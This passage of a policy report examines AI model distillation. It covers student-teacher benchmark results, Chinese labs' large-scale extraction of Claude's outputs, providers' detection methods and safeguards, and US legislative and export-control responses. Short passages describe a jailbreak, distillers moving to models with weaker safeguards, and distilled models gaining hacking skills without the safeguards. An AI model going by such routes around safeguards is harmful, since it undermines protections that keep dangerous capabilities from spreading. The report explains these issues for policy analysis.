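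DeepSeek got much better results with its R1 reasoning model as the teacher. According to *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026), the company fine-tuned Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models on about 800,000 samples selected with R1, without any reinforcement learning (RL). For comparison, DeepSeek trained another Qwen model, with 32 billion parameters, by RL alone (*DeepSeek-R1*, 2025). The table combines that model's scores with those that Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) lists for R1 and its students. MATH is a set of competition problems, and GPQA tests graduate-level science.

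| Model | Parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1, the teacher | 37 billion active | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 |
| Student | 32 billion | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 |
| Student | 14 billion | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 |
| Student | 7 billion | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 |
| Student | 1.5 billion | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 |
| RL alone | 32 billion | 47.0 | 91.6 | 55.0 |

The 14-billion-parameter student beat the RL-only model on all three tests with less than half the parameters. Even the 7-billion-parameter student did better in mathematics, though not in science. The science test, GPQA, depends more on knowledge, and small models can store less of it. The smallest student scored not far above the 25 per cent expected from guessing. The RL-only result comes from a single training recipe from early 2025, so a better one might have narrowed the gap.

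R1-Zero, DeepSeek's experimental model that learned to reason without worked examples, shows that RL alone does much better on a large base model. For each question it wrote 16 attempts, and each attempt that earned the reward r received the value

A = (r − mean reward) / (standard deviation of the rewards).

If 4 of the 16 attempts at a question are right and a right answer has a reward of 1, each right attempt gets a score of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training then makes the tokens of the right attempts more likely and those of the wrong ones less likely. With 32 questions in each of 10,400 steps, R1-Zero learned from about 5.3 million attempts. In the revised paper, its final AIME score is 77.9 per cent, higher than the 71 in the original version and close to R1's. But its reasoning was hard to read and mixed English with Chinese, so the team trained R1 on thousands of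 conversational examples before RL. R1-Zero isn't a perfectly clean test of learning without a teacher, because its base model may have been trained on machine-written text from the web.

A student model may need surprisingly little data. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on 1,000 questions with reasoning traces from Gemini. They chose these examples for difficulty, diversity and quality. They also made the model think for longer by adding "Wait" whenever it was about to stop. The model beat OpenAI's o1-preview by up to 27 per cent on competition mathematics. Longer thinking raised its AIME score from 50 to 57 per cent, a gain of only two problems out of 30.

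A thousand examples can't contain much mathematics. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026), which discusses the same experiment, concludes that the pretrained model already had a latent ability to reason. That is the most plausible explanation, and it also explains why imitation did so little for the weaker models of 2023. A small set of traces can therefore bring out an ability but can't replace the pretraining that produced it.

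The strongest model isn't always the best teacher. OpenThoughts, a 2025 project that built open collections of reasoning traces, got better student models from Alibaba's QwQ-32B than from the much larger R1. In *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, Lambert writes that the OpenThoughts and Olmo teams both found it very hard to switch to stronger teachers, and that a smaller, unexpected model was often better. Nobody has a full explanation, but a student may learn more from steps close to what it would have written itself.

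Microsoft AI's 2026 experiments give the best recent figure for how much data this copying requires. The team repeatedly trained a fresh copy of its base model, or a newer base model, on traces from its own RL runs. About a million traces were enough for the student to match the teacher. Much larger sets added little and left the student less room to explore when RL resumed. Adding more varied questions helped more than adding traces for the same question. The student and teacher came from the same model family, so a rival with a different or weaker base model would probably gain less from the same traces.

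### What Chinese documents reveal

Reuters searched more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job notices and government documents for evidence of distillation. Its November 2026 review, published by NDTV as *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals*, found that distillation had spread from academic experiments to ordinary industrial use. Chinese companies have developed software to automate it and employ specialists to prepare the material.

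In November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and translated them with GPT-4o mini. They assembled 10,750 training examples in two languages and used these to further train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. In April 2025, Alibaba researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than Chinese. They refined and scored this material before training smaller Qwen models on it. In 2026, a team from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the delivery company Meituan used GPT-4o to write plans for AI agents that program together. A former Alibaba engineer said the appeal is that a team pays once for an American model's answer to a hard question and can then reuse it as often as it likes.

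The same applies to military work. An earlier Reuters review, published by Defense News in July 2026, covered more than 80 papers and patents. One described how a Chinese military unit used GPT-3.5 to summarise sensitive source code, then used the summaries to train a domestic model that would run entirely inside military networks. Even if OpenAI closed the unit's account, it could not take back the summaries or the model.

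These documents show that distillation is common in China, but they provide little evidence of how much it contributed to the leading Chinese models. Most of the projects trained smaller models for specific tasks, and several used teacher models that were already well behind the best. A company that had broken a supplier's terms to build its flagship model would also be unlikely to disclose it.

### How much do Chinese developers depend on it?

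In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of extracting Claude's abilities through more than 16 million exchanges. It argued that Chinese labs' rapid advances depend in significant part on capabilities taken from American models, and that competitors could acquire these "in a fraction of the time, and at a fraction of the cost" of developing them. An American official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese labs have narrowed the gap, but two people familiar with Chinese developers' work called it one factor among several, including engineering, algorithms and model design. Moonshot has denied that it built its Kimi K3 model by distillation.

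Lambert thinks the data Moonshot and MiniMax obtained could meaningfully improve a model's post-training, though turning it into a better model is a research problem in itself. He guesses that each exchange held 10,000 to 25,000 tokens, which would give the two companies 150 to 400 billion tokens in total. For comparison, Olmo 3's set for supervised fine-tuning (SFT) held about 20 billion, and Epoch AI estimates that distilling R1 takes around 4 billion. Lambert considers DeepSeek's roughly 150,000 exchanges too few to matter.

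Lambert's main argument is that distilled data belongs near the start of post-training. It gives a model its first examples of a behaviour, but the developer must then generate and filter more data and run RL at length. In RL the model learns from its own attempts, which can't be copied from a rival's model. He expects distillation to account for less of the final result as developers spend more on RL.

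Beren Millidge of the AI company Zyphra agrees that losing access to American models would not greatly hamper Chinese labs. As a fallback, he says, a developer can have a model try each problem many times, train on the successful attempts, and repeat. He suspects that Chinese labs prefer distillation to hiring experts at home because it costs far less. According to Millidge, the usual bottleneck in RL is the variety and reliability of the training tasks, which distilled traces don't improve.

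Whether distillation affects only the starting point depends on how often the untrained model succeeds. A model that solves a task with probability p needs 1/p attempts on average for each success, or 1,000 attempts at a success rate of 0.1 per cent. If some distilled examples raise the rate to 5 per cent, the model needs only 20 attempts, which cuts the early computing by a factor of 50. A developer without those examples can still teach the skill by using more computing. But if the model never succeeds, the developer needs outside examples or easier tasks that lead up to the hard one, so distillation may determine whether the model learns the skill at all.

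Mathematics and coding are well past that point, since base models already solve many of the problems. But in new fields, Lambert thinks answers from a leading model would be very useful for a first round of SFT. His example is CritPt, a test of research-level physics on which American labs are far ahead. He also thought Claude Opus 4.6 was a valuable teacher of agentic work, meaning long tasks in which a model uses tools, but expected that advantage to shrink within months as other models improved.

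The two sides therefore disagree less than it seems. The passage Lambert quotes from Anthropic is about time and cost, and he accepts that distillation can help a lab catch up much faster in a particular skill. No one in the dispute shows that a student model can never surpass its teacher. Lambert notes that Claude Sonnet was once ahead of the larger Claude Opus, which he attributes largely to good distillation from Opus inside Anthropic. The two sides disagree about how much time distillation saves, and whether a lab that could no longer use it would fall permanently further behind.

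When the leading models keep improving, it is hard to separate how distillation affects a lab's speed from how it affects the level the lab can ultimately reach. Suppose distillation saves a lab four months in each new generation of models. Without it, the lab would reach every level four months later, so its best model on any given date would be weaker, even though no level was out of reach. The same effect can be measured as a capability gap on a given date or as a delay in reaching a given level.

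Nobody has measured the delay directly. That would take two leading models from the same developer, one trained with a rival's outputs and one without. Epoch AI draws on indirect evidence, such as how much more pretraining an ordinary model would need to match models trained on R1's outputs, and tentatively concludes that distillation can reduce the computing power needed severalfold. The saving varies widely by subject, from severalfold on GPQA to a hundredfold or more on MATH. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing as the Chinese labs MiniMax and Zhipu combined. If distillation cut the computing power needed to a third in every subject, it would reduce a tenfold disadvantage to about threefold. Epoch AI adds that distilled models may be tuned to particular benchmarks and do worse elsewhere, especially at recalling facts.

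The participants all have an interest in the conclusions they reach. Anthropic sells the models it accuses others of copying, and its argument supports tighter controls on chips and access, which American officials have an interest in defending. Lambert has helped build open models with synthetic data from models his team didn't own, and Millidge says Zyphra distils too, so both would lose from a crackdown on distillation. These interests don't make any of them wrong, but published training runs support Lambert and Millidge's account of the mechanism. Anthropic knows more than they do about who used Claude and for what, but not about what the data did for the resulting models.

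### Microsoft trains without a teacher

Microsoft has since tried to train a model without other companies' traces. It pretrained MAI-Thinking-1's base model on 30 trillion tokens of public and licensed text, used no synthetic data at that stage and tried to remove machine-written pages. Microsoft AI says the model had not been trained on any reasoning traces before RL began. For mathematics, science and competitive programming, the team assembled more than five million problems from textbooks, papers, forums, competitions and commercial suppliers. The model attempted each problem 16 times. The team kept only the problems with a success rate between 5 and 80 per cent, and the model then made 128 attempts at each.

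The finished model scored 97 per cent on the 2025 AIME and 52.8 per cent on SWE-Bench Pro, a test of software engineering. The Decoder (*Build 2026*) judged it roughly level with DeepSeek V3.2. In November 2026 Microsoft claimed that a larger successor, MAI-Base-2, trained with the company's own RL system, had passed Claude Opus 4.8 on a combined reasoning benchmark (Free Press Journal, *Microsoft Develops Rocket AI Framework To Train Advanced Models Independently*).

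Microsoft has a commercial reason to advertise independence, since it wants to rely less on other AI companies and sells its models as products of clean data. Millidge doubts that the team removed every reasoning trace, because such traces are now all over the internet. Even a few might matter, given how much s1 gained from a thousand examples. Still, traces from the web could hardly account for most of the model's ability, so the result is strong evidence that a developer can reach a high level of capability without a rival's model.

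Microsoft pretrained the base model on 8,000 advanced Nvidia chips, which most Chinese labs would struggle to get, so the experiment doesn't show that working without a teacher is quick or affordable. Lambert describes access to a closed model as a way for a lab short of chips to benefit from more computing, since the teacher's owner does the computing needed to generate the data. A ban on distillation would therefore most hurt the labs already constrained by chip controls.

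### Open-weight teachers

A developer that can't use Claude or GPT can download an open-weight model, one whose parameters its maker has published, and run it on its own machines. No supplier then sees the questions or can cut off the answers. The developer also gets the full reasoning traces and the probability of every token, which makes the original form of distillation possible again. It can also have the student write its own attempts and the teacher rate each token. Closed services generally don't give customers enough information to do this. Lambert describes a version with several teachers as an increasingly important part of post-training.

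American companies already train on the outputs of Chinese models. Thinking Machines, an American AI company, pretrained its Inkling model independently but began its supervised fine-tuning with data generated by Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, according to Sequoia Capital's *To Distill, or Not to Distill?*. Sequoia notes that this was lawful, whereas using Claude's or GPT's outputs for the same purpose would have broken their owners' terms. If Chinese developers did learn from American models without permission, some of that capability may now be returning to American companies through open weights.

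Sequoia Capital proposes that American labs sell approved companies the right to train on their models' outputs, with audits and a delay before the newest models are included. The start-ups Sequoia invests in would be obvious customers. They would gain a legal source of training data, but everyone else could still train on the outputs of Chinese open models.

An open model used as a teacher can pass on only what it can do, and Epoch AI finds that the best open models have stayed a roughly constant distance behind the best closed ones. A closed lab can therefore protect a new skill for about as long as it takes an open model to acquire it. That period would grow if open developers stopped releasing their models. Sequoia Capital cites a Reuters report that Chinese authorities have discussed limiting foreign access to the country's most advanced models, though they have announced no final policy.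 Such a limit would leave Western developers without newer teachers, but they could keep training with the models they had already downloaded.

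## Can companies and governments stop rivals from training on a model's outputs?

A company that keeps its model closed has more control over the model's answers than a publisher has over its public web pages, because every question passes through the company's servers and it can refuse any customer. But the company makes money by selling answers to people it doesn't know, and an answer that fixes one customer's code can also help train another customer's model. To prevent distillation without losing ordinary business, the company has to identify which customers are using its answers to train models.

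### What the providers say happened

In February 2026 OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all said they had been targets of distillation, as Lawfare reported. Google described an attack of 100,000 queries to Gemini. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), MiniMax had over 13 million exchanges with Claude, Moonshot 3.4 million and DeepSeek 150,000, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running, and saw MiniMax move nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release.

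By September the count was more than ten times as high. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) accuses seven Chinese companies of distilling Claude since February and gives figures for five of them.

| Company | Period counted in 2026 | Exchanges | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | 23 million | 250,000 |
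| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | 400,000 | 20,000 |

These counts add up to about 190 million exchanges. The total could be higher, since three of the counts cover less than three weeks and Anthropic can only count what it detects. But many of the exchanges were not training examples. Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up reasoning it had already collected, and Alibaba also had Claude help build its reinforcement learning environments.

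Anthropic also accuses Moonshot and DeepSeek of passing some of their customers' requests to Claude without telling the customers, then keeping answers for training. It says Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 requests in ten days. Some requests contained company code, login details or surveillance records, so the practice may have harmed those customers as well as Anthropic.

Outsiders can't check these figures, because the evidence is in Anthropic's private logs. The figures have also changed quickly. Kundu, in *Anthropic accuses China's Alibaba of stealing Claude's AI capabilities*, reports that Anthropic put Alibaba's exchanges at 28.8 million between 22 April and 5 June in a June letter to two senators. Either the campaign grew a great deal over the summer or Anthropic got better at detecting it.

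The accused companies have said little. Latent Space noted in February that none of the first three companies accused had responded, and Alibaba and Z.ai did not answer journalists' later requests for comment. Moonshot, however, has denied building its Kimi K3 model by distillation. The fullest reply came from Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime. He said in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) that distillation is common across the industry and that Anthropic wants to "kick away the ladder". Anthropic has since accused SenseTime too.

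The US government supports the companies' account. A joint advisory in September from the National Security Agency, the FBI and the country's cybersecurity agency named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. The agencies think the Chinese government probably knew, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026). CyberScoop quotes their claim that distillation is "the core—not merely a supplement" of these companies' strategy. This claim goes well beyond what published training runs can support. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, which favours sanctions, had acknowledged after the White House's first statement in April that the public record didn't show how central distillation was to any particular lab.

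### How providers defend their models

Anthropic's terms of service forbid unauthorised distillation, and it doesn't sell access to Claude in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries elsewhere. But the terms don't bind someone who gets Claude's answers from a customer, and the ownership rule works only if Anthropic knows who owns the customer. Anthropic therefore asks some customers to prove their identity, for example when an account seems to be reselling Claude or operating from a country where Anthropic doesn't offer it.

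Providers also look for coordinated traffic, since a distiller's individual requests can seem ordinary. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt that tells Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning. Many customers might send something like that, but tens of thousands of variations from hundreds of accounts, all aimed at the same narrow skill, are much more suspicious. Anthropic runs programs called classifiers that flag suspicious requests. It also tries to trace linked accounts to the organisation behind them, because banning accounts one at a time achieves little when new ones replace them.

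A company that sees only its own traffic may miss a campaign spread over several providers. The Straits Times' *US House to weigh penalties on AI model copying by Chinese firms* reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had begun sharing information about distillation by April. But competitors that exchange information about customers risk breaking antitrust law, and Just Security reports that this legal uncertainty has limited the sharing. Just Security recommends that the government issue a statement like the 2014 one that reassured companies about sharing information on cyberattacks.

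Other defences make the answers less useful for training. A student model learns most from the teacher's reasoning, so Claude now gives customers a summary of its reasoning and keeps the full version encrypted. The customer's software sends the encrypted reasoning back with each new message so that Claude can continue it. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* describes a check, added in 2026, that returns an error if the instructions, tools or earlier messages have changed since Claude produced the reasoning. On several of the newest models, only the account that created the reasoning, or a linked one, can use it. A transcript that someone sells or leaks is therefore less useful to whoever obtains it.

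### What the defences cost honest customers

Many developers had good reasons to edit earlier parts of a conversation. For example, a program that works on a task for hours may replace old messages with a summary to save space, or add tools halfway through. Such software may now need rewriting. Developers can have the service discard the old reasoning and carry on, but Anthropic warns that Claude may then use significantly more tokens. Anthropic offers its own features for summarising conversations and changing tools, and says that leaving the conversation unedited saves money because the service can reuse earlier processing. The check applies to everyone using Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, but for Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5 and two smaller models it applies only to accounts created on or after 31 August 2026.

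Hiding the reasoning also makes it harder for customers to find out why the model got something wrong. Researchers who study how models reason lose the same information that distillers do.

Some honest customers will also look like distillers. Anthropic claims a false positive rate of less than 0.1 per cent, according to Reuters' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*. Suppose that rate applies to requests and that one request in a thousand comes from a distiller. In a million requests, 1,000 would come from distillers, and the system could wrongly flag up to 999 of the other 999,000. About half the flagged requests could then be from honest customers.

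### How much did Anthropic's safeguards reduce distillation?

On 12 October 2026 Anthropic said that the number of reasoning tokens distillers extracted from Claude was "10 to 100 times lower than it was before". It had also banned tens of thousands of accounts. Nobody outside the company has confirmed the reduction, which applies only to Claude. Anthropic can count only the extraction it detects, so if some distillers became harder to detect, the measured drop would be larger than the real one.

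Even if the claim is accurate, its importance depends on how much data a distiller needs. Microsoft AI found that about a million reasoning traces were enough for a student model to match its teacher when both came from the same model family. Suppose each exchange in Anthropic's September figures supplied one usable trace and the safeguards cut every company's collection by the same factor. A tenfold cut would reduce 190 million exchanges to 19 million, and a hundredfold cut would leave 1.9 million, still nearly twice what Microsoft needed.

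But the five companies are competitors, and each presumably needs its own set. If each kept collecting at its average daily rate, divided by 10 or 100, it would need this long to gather a million traces:

| Company | Before the cut | After a tenfold cut | After a hundredfold cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | under 1 day | 6 days | 61 days |
| DeepSeek | 1 day | 12 days | 116 days |
| Moonshot | 4 days | 40 days | 400 days |
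| Zhipu | 5 days | 50 days | 500 days |
| Xiaomi | 50 days | 500 days | 5,000 days |

A tenfold cut would hardly affect Alibaba or DeepSeek. A hundredfold cut would delay them by two to four months and make a dataset of this size impractical for the others. Anthropic's claim is uncertain enough that the cut could be anything from a nuisance to a serious obstacle.

The assumptions could be wrong in either direction. Many of the original exchanges weren't usable traces, which would make the real waits longer. But a company teaching one narrow skill may need far fewer than a million traces. The s1 experiment improved a model's mathematics with only 1,000. Anthropic says distillation brought significant gains in its own research with fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected.

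Distillers can also switch to another model. According to Anthropic's September report, Zhipu first tried to distil the hacking skills of Fable, which was Anthropic's best generally available model at the time, but gave up because the safeguards spoiled the results. Its employees moved to the older Opus 4.6 and to another American company's leading model because they thought their safeguards were weaker. This is evidence that strong safeguards can protect a particular model. But a reported drop in distillation of one provider's models may partly reflect a shift to its competitors, so a figure for Claude alone doesn't measure how much distillation fell overall.

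### Have the safeguards slowed Chinese developers?

In late November, The Business Times reported in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) that the Chinese company Z.ai had planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, that month but hadn't done so. Two unnamed people confirmed the delay, and one of them said that increasingly effective safeguards against distillation were partly responsible.

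The insider's account is the only direct evidence that the safeguards have delayed a Chinese model, and it is weak. GLM-5.5 has roughly 3 trillion parameters, four times as many as the model on which Z.ai built GLM-5.4, so ordinary engineering problems could also have delayed it. An insider might also prefer to blame American companies. The insider said that Z.ai had still hoped to finish by the end of the year, but that new American restrictions on computing might delay the model further, into 2027.

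Moonshot usually leaves six months between major releases, and in the same article it forecasts that this interval will grow to a year or more if it loses all access to computing power abroad. A US rule that took effect on 19 November requires licences for much of the overseas computing that Chinese companies rent. Because the rule and the safeguards arrived within weeks of each other and both make training harder, it will be difficult to tell from release dates alone how much each contributed to any delay.

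### Routes that remain open

A developer that can't query Claude directly can buy other people's conversations with it. Some services that resell access to American models save their users' exchanges and sell them, often without the users' knowledge. Anthropic says SenseTime bought such transcripts. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) describes this route as particularly hard to block, because many of the conversations came from genuine customers. Their requests don't follow the repetitive pattern that reveals distillation. Summarising and encrypting a model's reasoning makes these logs less valuable, but the buyer still gets the final answers and a record of the model's tool use.

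Companies can also hide behind affiliates. Anthropic's ban on Chinese-owned subsidiaries covers openly declared ones, but Anthropic says MiniMax set up a company with no visible connection to MiniMax that resells only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. Anthropic infers that MiniMax wanted to collect the exchanges for training. Checking a customer's address or payment card wouldn't reveal such a connection. The provider would have to investigate who controls the company, which is slow and expensive for every small customer.

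Releasing a distilled model's weights spreads its capabilities even further. If one laboratory distils Claude and publishes the resulting model, other developers can train on that model without contacting Anthropic. According to research cited by Just Security, capabilities from a few Chinese labs are already spreading to others this way, and sanctions against named companies can't easily reach the later recipients.

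### What governments have done

On 23 April 2026 the White House's science office issued a memorandum accusing foreign organisations, mainly in China, of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to distil American models. It promised to share information with American companies, help them improve their defences and explore ways to hold the culprits accountable. The State Department reportedly told its diplomats the next day to warn other governments and sent a formal message to Beijing. Lawfare doubted these steps would frighten Chinese labs. The September advisory fulfilled part of the promise by recommending ways to detect and prevent distillation, but it imposed no penalties.

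The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act (H.R. 8283), which Representative Bill Huizenga introduced on 15 April, would create penalties for extracting capabilities from closed American models. The government would have 180 days to identify companies in countries such as China and Russia that do this, along with the suppliers of fraudulent accounts. It would publish their names. Officials would then vote on whether to add them to the Entity List, a Commerce Department blacklist of companies that American exporters need a licence to supply. The president could also choose to freeze their American assets. According to Just Security, this discretion would give the United States something to bargain with, since it could offer to hold back if the companies stopped.

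A House committee approved the bill 43 to 0, according to The Lobby News' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*, but it has not become law. Hansen (2026) was still urging Congress to pass it in mid-November, in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*. Supporters had hoped to attach it to the annual defence bill. In early December, Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that congressional leaders had agreed to include three measures in the defence bill, all on chips or chipmaking machines. If Congress doesn't pass the model theft bill by early January 2027, it will lapse and its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

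Two House members introduced a more modest bill on 22 October. It would have the government's standards institute, NIST, work with companies to define distillation attacks and write voluntary standards for preventing them. MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Bill Would Task NIST With AI Cyber Defense Standards* reports that the bill went to the House science committee.

The Commerce Department needs no new law to blacklist companies for distillation. In April a House committee's report urged it to consider listing DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. By mid-October the department had listed no one over distillation, according to Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action*. It added seven companies on 23 November, but Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, identify them as South-East Asian firms, including a data-centre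 company suspected of helping China get restricted chips. That month the House's Homeland Security and China committees again recommended penalising companies that distil American models illicitly.

On 12 June the Commerce Department put export controls on two American models, Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, though not because of distillation. Kundu connects the controls with fears that China could use the models and notes that they came two days after Anthropic's letter about Alibaba. But *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) traces them to a jailbreak (a way of getting a model to ignore its safeguards) that Amazon's chief executive had reportedly told the government about. Anthropic couldn't tell in real time which users were foreign, so it withdrew both models from everyone. On 26 June the department let about 100 American companies, agencies and laboratories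 use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls completely on 30 June but reserved the right to reconsider.

For the first two weeks, nobody outside Anthropic could use either model, which also prevented distillation through the normal service. Legion LegalTech, an American company with developers in Canada, sued the government over the harm to its business. If a provider can't reliably check its customers' nationality, it can comply with a nationality-based rule only by shutting out customers from its own country as well.

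China has rejected the accusations and threatened unspecified "countermeasures" if the United States uses them as an excuse to contain Chinese AI, according to Tom's Hardware. China has an obvious way to retaliate because American companies now rely on its open models. The Homeland Security Committee's joint report found that these models are widely used across the American economy because they are cheap, easy to adapt and nearly as good as the best. Freezing a Chinese developer's assets could create legal problems for American firms that have built products on its models. Just Security favours sanctions but recommends licences and transition periods to limit the damage.

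### The case against restriction

Distillation is a standard research method, and even Anthropic calls it legitimate when the model's owner agrees. A June amendment containing much of H.R. 8283's language (House Rules Committee, 2026) describes training that follows the owner's terms as legitimate and "fundamentally distinct" from an extraction attack. But the owner sets those terms, and they can forbid using a model's answers to build a competing one. The bill's penalties would apply only to entities in countries of concern, so an American university wouldn't face sanctions. It could still lose its account, or lose access to Chinese open models whose outputs it had lawfully used for training. A crackdown could leave researchers and small developers more dependent on the few companies with the best closed models.

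Some critics also doubt the companies' motives. Stratechery's *Anthropic's Safety Superpower* sympathizes with people who see Anthropic's warnings about its models as marketing. Protection from distillation would help Anthropic's business, but the safety argument doesn't depend on its motives. Anthropic says it found that distilling a leading model can help the student model acquire dangerous biological or hacking skills even when the collected answers contain little about either, because general reasoning carries over. The student model doesn't inherit the safeguards. If other researchers confirm this, blocking questions about viruses or hacking won't be enough to stop those skills from spreading. Limiting distillation wouldn't be enough either, since a single successful distiller could publish its model.

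Restriction does not have to work as well for those who favour it to preserve the American lead. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, argues that each generation of distilled models gives Chinese developers lasting gains just as AI may begin to speed up AI research. On that view, even a few months' delay could be valuable, and a hundredfold cut might achieve it. The benefit would shrink if Chinese developers used the delay to build up their own reinforcement learning.

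The charge of inconsistency probably does the companies the most public harm. Tom's Hardware points out that OpenAI and Anthropic trained on pirated books and articles taken from the web. Anthropic defended its training on books as fair use, and a distiller could make much the same argument about Claude's answers. The companies can reply that the distillers broke a contract and used false identities, whereas anyone can read a public web page. That reply helps defend training on web pages, but not on the books that Anthropic downloaded from pirate sites.

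## Do export controls and data transfer laws reach training data?

The US government used export controls to cut off foreign access to two of Anthropic's models in June 2026, but it has no comparable control on the text used to train them. American export law applies to information about making or using particular goods, and it exempts almost anything already published. Laws on sending personal data abroad do block the transfer of some datasets, but legislators wrote them mainly to protect privacy and prevent espionage.

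### When a dataset counts as technology

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the Export Administration Regulations, which cover goods, software and "technology". *Technology Definitions*, from the Pentagon's technology security agency (DTSA), says technology is legally defined as information necessary for developing, producing, using or repairing an item. The information can take any form, including a blueprint, a table or a conversation. BIS also lists items that need a licence for some destinations. Under the *General Technology Note* (University of Washington), the controls extend to technology "required" for a listed item, meaning the part of the information peculiarly responsible for the item's controlled performance.

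The Commerce Control List has no general category for datasets, so whether a dataset is controlled depends on its contents. Exporting machine settings and measurements from a factory that makes advanced chips would probably require a licence, because a competitor could use them to make listed chips. Exporting photographs of the finished chips, collected to train a program that sorts them, probably wouldn't. BIS's rules exclude information about weapons, which the State Department regulates separately.

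Even if any training corpus counts as technology because nobody can develop a model without one, that would change little as long as the list doesn't include language models. Exporters can send unlisted technology to most buyers without a licence. The main exceptions depend on who the buyer is or what the buyer will do with it. BIS warned in May 2025 that Americans may need a licence to provide any support that could help train a model for a company headquartered in China, if they know the model is for military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. The warning doesn't cover ordinary sales of training tasks to a Chinese lab.

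The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has controlled a tool for making training data without controlling the data itself. An export control entry that CustomsMobile dates from January 2020 to January 2023 covered a program for marking objects such as vehicles and houses in geospatial images and training a neural network to find them, but it didn't cover the images.

### Why published data is exempt

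Most pretraining text would fall outside export controls, even if it described listed goods in detail. *§ 734.7 Published* (eCFR), a section of the regulations, exempts unclassified information once someone has made it available to the public without restricting its further distribution. Posting it on an open website or selling it by subscription to anyone who wants to buy it is enough. Researchers may also send an unpublished dataset to a foreign co-author or journal editor, provided they intend to make it public if the journal accepts it.

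Open corpora such as FineWeb and the Common Pile therefore fall outside the regulations. It is less clear whether the exemption covers a licensed database whose customers may not pass it on. A company that needs a licence to send a dataset to one Chinese customer could also avoid the requirement by posting the dataset online for everyone. Few companies would give away valuable data for that reason, but a laboratory that publishes its data anyway would lose nothing.

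In *Revisions to Definitions in the Export Administration Regulations*, BIS called the exclusion of published information a long-standing position. But some published encryption software remains controlled, and so do files posted online that a computer-controlled machine tool can use to make a gun. The government could add a similar exception for hazardous datasets, but it would face the objection that requiring a licence to share published information is censorship.

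American case law partly supports that objection. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice*, a mathematician challenged a rule that required an export licence before he could publish an encryption program online. In 1999 a federal appeals panel held that the rule was an unlawful prior restraint, meaning that it let officials block speech in advance. The court later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, and the government loosened its rules in the meantime, so the ruling isn't binding. In *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), the Supreme Court treated pharmacy records as speech when it struck down a Vermont law that restricted their sale for marketing. The argument for protecting a corpus of articles and books is even stronger, since people wrote them to be read.

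The government could reply that nobody reads trillions of tokens, and that it already regulates gun files because of what a machine can do with them. It could also cite the Supreme Court's January 2025 decision upholding the law that required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or leave the American market. The Court relied on the risk that China would get Americans' private data. That reasoning is much stronger for private records than for pages that anyone can load. A control on published text would also do little good, because a foreign developer could crawl the same pages from its own country.

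### The rule on model weights

The Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule in January 2025, a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips and some models. According to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, the rule required a licence to export the weights of any closed model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. It didn't control open-weight models. The text in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025) also covered weights produced abroad if the data centre used chips subject to American controls. A government would struggle to write a similar rule for text, because nobody needs a controlled chip to write a web page or an exam question.

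The rule's controls on models did not extend to the datasets used to train them. Its guidelines for data centres protected weights and "proprietary techniques used for advanced AI training", and exempted the "intentional publication of model weights, data, or code".

BIS announced in May 2025 that it wouldn't enforce the rule. On 19 November 2026 it formally removed most of the rule, including the entry for model weights, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains. The rule on Chinese companies' overseas computing replaces it, and none of the changes the law firm lists concerns training data.

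Export-control proposals in Congress have also focused on enforcement and, as in the annual defence bill, on chips. IANS's *US senators target China tech loopholes* describes four bills from August 2026, one of which would require a yearly assessment of Chinese AI. The article says the assessment would cover chips, factories, models and humanoid robots, but doesn't mention training data. Representative McCaul's demand that data suppliers stop helping Chinese military companies is closer to a control on training data, but it isn't law.

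### America's rule on bulk personal data

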